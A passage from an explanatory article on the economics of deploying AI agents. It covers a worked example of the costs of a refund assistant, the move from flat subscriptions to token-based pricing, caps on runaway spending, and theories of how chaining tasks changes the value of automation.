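| Assistant, careful review of everything | $0.12 | $2.00 | $0.58 | $0.16 | $2.86 |
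| Stronger model, no review | $0.36 | – | $0.26 | $0.40 | $1.02 |

Quick approval costs more than it saves. Carefully reviewing every case makes the assistant more expensive than giving an employee a draft to finish, but it misses the fewest errors. Carefully reviewing every case becomes cheaper than reviewing selected cases once an unnoticed error costs more than about $380, so the shop might review every refund above that amount and only a selection of the rest. The stronger model now saves 42 cents per case instead of six because it also halves the expensive errors.

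### Costs outside the sum

Someone also has to build and maintain the assistant. If that costs $60,000 a year, and the assistant with selective review saves $2.24 per case compared with a person working alone, the shop breaks even at about 27,000 cases a year. But giving the person a draft letter is also cheaper than having them work alone. Compared with that option, the assistant saves only $1.26 per case, so the shop needs about 48,000 cases a year, or 130 a day, to break even. A business case that compares an agent only with fully manual work will overstate the agent's advantage.

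McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* describes similar proportions in banking. For a customer-service agent, tokens are often only 20% to 25% of the costs that vary with use, and human oversight is 70% to 75%. In one example, an agent that helps sign up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers raises the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000, so the cost per customer falls from $4–$6 to $3–$4.

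McKinsey also estimates that agents could cut the full cost of opening a bank account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, including the cost of staff to oversee the agents. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, based this illustration on standard benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that any bank has saved this much.

Similar caution applies to EY's *Unlocking agentic value*, which puts the cost of a customer-service interaction at $0.04 in 2023 and $1.20 in 2026, a 30-fold rise. The chart cites "EY analysis" of deployments the firm had observed, but doesn't give the number of companies, the models or the method. The text says only that a chat that once cost $0.04 "may" now cost $1.20. For comparison, the cost of the refund rises from $0.02 to $0.12, or to $0.35 without a cache. EY's figure is possible for a system with several subagents, but it isn't a measured average.

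EY's list of costs is more useful. EY found that most companies budget for tokens, licences and infrastructure but leave out oversight, retraining and the expected cost of failures. In the refund example, the omitted items make up most of the total cost.

### Why flat subscriptions came under strain

A flat subscription works when customers' use doesn't vary much, or when extra use costs the seller little. It worked well enough for chat because a person can read only so many answers in a day. An agent's use isn't limited this way, because it can make thousands of calls from one instruction and keep working while its user is asleep.

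The coding sessions described earlier vary widely in cost. At list prices, a $20 monthly subscription would cover 32 median sessions or two average ones, while each of the most expensive 1% of sessions would use up at least about nine months of fees. The seller's own costs are below list prices, but they vary just as widely between customers. Raising the flat price doesn't solve the problem, because light users would leave and heavy users would stay.

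Limiting the number of requests didn't reliably control costs either. The code editor Cursor had given subscribers to its $20 Pro plan 500 requests a month, with requests to Anthropic's Sonnet models counting double. On June 16, 2025, it replaced that limit with $20 of model use at the prices developers pay. The company said its hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Cursor*).

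Many Cursor customers expected the service to stop when they reached their limit, as it had before, and ran up large bills instead. The company apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4 (Cursor, 2025). Use remained unlimited when the software chose the model automatically.

Larger sellers followed in 2026:

| Date | Product | Old terms | New terms |
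|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 2025 | Cursor Pro | 500 requests for $20 a month | $20 of model use for $20 a month, then more at cost |
| April 2026 | Claude for large companies | Fixed price per user | $10 or $20 per user a month for access, with all tokens billed separately |
| June 1, 2026 | GitHub Copilot | A monthly number of "premium requests" | Credits equal to the monthly price, which users spend on tokens |

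GitHub (2026) explained the reason most clearly. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the longer sessions. Prices stayed at $10 a month for Copilot Pro and $19 per user for the Business plan, and simple code completions remained unmetered. But users who run out of credits can no longer continue on a cheaper model. Business customers got $30 of credits per user from June to August and $19 after that, so a company that budgeted from its summer use would have run short in September.

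Anthropic's change went further, because the fee for each user includes no usage. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reports that customers also had to commit to a minimum monthly spend based on Anthropic's estimate of their needs. Existing customers move to the new terms when they renew, and Anthropic now sells a single type of enterprise seat, priced the same way.

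The shift toward usage-based pricing has been uneven. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced seats for its coding agent, Codex, that had no fixed fee and charged for each token (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026). In June it stopped offering new ones on its Business plan, though existing seats continued.

Usage-based pricing moves the risk of an expensive session from the seller to the customer. This is fair when the customer controls how much work the agent does. But when the seller designs the agent, the customer also pays for repeated steps and badly managed context, which the seller then has less reason to fix.

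### Paying for outcomes

A seller could instead charge for each refund the assistant completes, however many calls it takes. The seller then bears the cost of long runs and has a reason to make the assistant efficient.

Suppose the price is $1 per completed refund request and the assistant fails as often as before. The shop pays no fee for the 13% of cases that go to an employee, but it pays for the 2% with unnoticed errors because they look completed. The total per case is $2.19, made up of $0.87 in fees, $0.52 in repairs and $0.80 in unnoticed errors. That is $0.75 more than the shop's own assistant costs without review, but the shop avoids the $60,000 a year for building and upkeep, so paying per outcome is cheaper below 80,000 cases a year.

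The contract has to define a completed case carefully. If a case counts as resolved when the customer doesn't write again, the seller earns its fee when a customer with a valid claim gives up. The shop could require the seller to return the fee and pay part of the loss if a later review overturns a decision. It should also avoid paying $1 for questions about opening hours that a single completion could answer for two cents.

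Outcome pricing suits refund handling better than programming, where buyer and seller may disagree for weeks about whether a change is finished or whether it caused a later fault.

### Overruns and caps

A company that rewards AI use can quickly use up its budget. Uber ranked teams by how much they used AI tools and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) then reported a limit of $1,500 per employee per month for each coding tool, so an employee with two tools could still spend $36,000 a year.

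In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools while lowering the cost per token. The methods included better caching, a different default model and showing engineers what they spent per hour (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Naga credited engineering and denied that restricting access had reduced costs, but a cap had been in place since at least June, and he didn't say whether total use had risen or fallen.

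A lower cost per token often doesn't lower the bill. Rogelberg cites a Bain estimate that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Together, those changes would multiply spending by 2.75.

Amazon and Meta also reversed course and dropped their leaderboards, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). The businesses that use AI most were spending about $7,500 per employee a month, according to the payment company Ramp. The Information found that many large companies still stayed with Claude Code after usage-based pricing raised their costs. They may have stayed because they find it worth the money or because they don't want the trouble of switching.

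Some companies now divide the budget among teams. GitHub lets a business pool its employees' credits, so heavy users can draw on credits that others don't need. The business can also set limits for the whole company, a department or one person, and GitHub emails administrators as users approach their limits. Charging each team for its use gives managers a reason to question waste, but a team may also cut an agent that saves another department money. If the shop's support team pays for the refund assistant but the finance team benefits from fewer wrong payments, the support team has little reason to buy the stronger model.

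Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing employees' AI use because a company that overspends can recover the next quarter, but may not recover if it falls behind. This is a reasonable argument for generous budgets while employees are learning what the tools can do. It doesn't apply to software stuck in a loop, because nobody learns from that spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes an agent that got stuck in a loop over one weekend at the billing-software company Maxio.

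### Stopping a runaway agent

A monthly budget catches that kind of fault too late, because the invoice arrives after the agent has spent the money. EY recommends spending ceilings, limits on the number of calls and automatic shutoffs for each agent, workflow and business unit. The refund assistant normally costs less than 20 cents per case, so the software could stop any run that reaches $1 and pass the case to an employee. At 1,000 cases a day, normal spending is under $200, and a daily ceiling of $400 would leave room for a busy day. The gateway or other ordinary code should enforce both limits.

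Many companies lack such limits. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports an August survey by the technology site VentureBeat of 107 companies:

| Main way of controlling agents' spending | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Caps or throttling built into the platform | 30% |
| Their own gateway software | 25% |
| Routing work to cheaper models | About 25% |
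| Only monitoring after the event | 21% |

The 21% have no way to stop an agent in real time. The true share may be larger, because routing makes each call cheaper but doesn't end a loop. The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each company gave one answer, so up to 46% may have relied on methods that can't halt a run. But some companies that named routing probably also had a cap.

The 21% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the 107 companies were a random sample. The share with only after-the-fact monitoring differed little by company size, at 18% of companies with at least 10,000 employees and 23% of smaller ones.

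### $2,400 a day

The highest spending is at a company that makes the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That daily figure is more than Uber allows an employee to spend on a coding tool in a month. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

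OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its real cost is lower. Its staff are also unusually expensive, and even a small improvement in its models may be worth a great deal. A company with ordinary programmers therefore can't conclude from OpenAI's use that spending $2,400 a day would pay off. The figure will probably soon be out of date, too. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson also values the researchers' use at list prices and finds that it is growing very rapidly.

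The agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but their success varied by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models. If a project needed one job of each kind and the failures were independent, agents would complete both about 20% of the time. Economists have recently studied how such uneven abilities affect the value of automation.

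### Why neighbouring steps belong together

When tasks form a sequence and a person has to check the AI's work, several neighbouring steps can share one check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why it can therefore be a mistake to assign each task separately to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, as companies often do when planning automation.

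In their model, a person needs time *t* to instruct the AI and check one attempt at a step, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The AI tries again until it succeeds, so the expected time is *t*/*q*. When the AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last, and the expected time is

*t* of the last step / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Adding a step saves a check or some manual work but makes the whole attempt more likely to fail. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, here in minutes:

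| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes. Giving all three steps to the AI takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 minutes, even though a person is better at two of them. The AI needs about four attempts on average, but the person spends only four minutes checking each one.

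The weak step still limits the gain. Making step 1 perfect would save less than a minute, while raising step 2 from 30% to 60% would save almost eight minutes. The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, the same four steps take 28 minutes when easy and hard ones alternate, and using AI saves no time. They take about 24 minutes when the two easy steps are next to each other.

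Better models may therefore bring no benefit for a while and then a sudden one. Each of those easy steps takes eight minutes by hand and six to check. If the AI succeeds at each step less than about 61% of the time, doing both by hand is faster. Improving its success rate from 60% to 70% therefore saves almost four minutes, while improving it from 50% to 60% saves nothing.

The model assumes that the check catches every failure. If the check in the three-step example caught only 80% of failures, 37% of the results the person accepted would be wrong, because about three-quarters of attempts fail. If the AI did only step 3, the share would be about 2%. Long chains are a good choice when the final result is easy to verify, as with a program that has thorough tests, but they are dangerous when an early mistake is hard to spot in the final result, as in a polished letter.

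The theory adds a reason for having an employee approve the whole refund once, because separate approvals would mean reading the same order several times. But checks in ordinary code take almost no staff time, so the shop can keep them between steps without losing the benefit of the chain.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a related result by assuming that task qualities multiply. The name refers to the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If three tasks have qualities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the overall quality is 0.41. Making the two good tasks perfect raises it only to 0.5, while raising the weak one to 0.9 gives 0.73.

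In their theory, workers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks and do those better. Partial automation can then raise workers' income, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that estimates of how many jobs AI replaces will be too high if they simply add up the tasks it can do. An employer gets better results only if workers spend the saved time on the weak task. If the shop's assistant saves staff an hour a day and they spend it approving harmless refunds, the service doesn't improve.

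Demirer and colleagues tested their theory by combining records of the tasks in each occupation, and of the steps in business processes, with Anthropic's data on use of Claude. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than would happen by chance. It was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the steps next to it, and it was used less in processes where the suitable steps were scattered. A language model put the occupations' tasks in order, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had ordered. This is good evidence that the order of steps affects where people use AI, but it doesn't show that the companies made money from using it.

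### Returns so far

Evidence on profits is much weaker than evidence on use. Uber is the most informative case because the company had a strong incentive to report success. In May 2026, its president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, conceded that it was hard to connect heavy use of coding agents to more useful features for customers, and said the link was "not there yet."

This is what the theory predicts if writing code was never the main obstacle. Someone still has to decide which features customers want, review the changes and release them safely. But there are simpler explanations. Uber may have wasted many of the tokens, as its leaderboards encouraged, or the benefits may be real but hard to measure.

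Results are mixed in customer service, the closest match to the refund assistant. In a Deloitte survey of contact centres, as summarised by TechIntelPro, 64% of service leaders reported higher staff productivity, but only 39% reported a lower cost per contact. The gap suggests that higher productivity doesn't automatically reduce costs. The survey also found that 43% expected AI to cut costs by 30% or more within three years. The figures are managers' own assessments, and Deloitte sells a customer-service platform.

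Profit margins across the whole stock market are limited evidence of whether AI deployments pay. Rogelberg reports that margins at the seven largest US technology companies rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins in the rest of the S&P 500 grew much less, and infers from this that few companies outside technology have earned a return on AI. But interest rates, wages and tariffs also affect margins, and several of the seven make money by selling AI, not by using it. Such data also wouldn't show a modest saving in one department.

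The theory of chained tasks predicts small gains before a threshold and large ones after it, so disappointing results can't easily disprove it. A better test is whether companies gain more when they rearrange the work around AI. Demirer and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment in which all the startups had the same tools and training, but only some founders learned how to reorganise production around the tools. The results fit the older finding that information technology raises productivity mainly when a company also changes how it works.

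The shop can measure its return with a similar comparison. For a few weeks, it could randomly assign each refund request to the assistant or to an employee with a draft letter, and record staff time, repairs, complaints and model costs for both groups. Employees would also have to recheck a sample of closed cases, because unnoticed errors are the largest uncertainty in the calculation. Reliably distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate would require rechecking about 2,300 cases in each group, or roughly 300 hours of work in total at four minutes a case.
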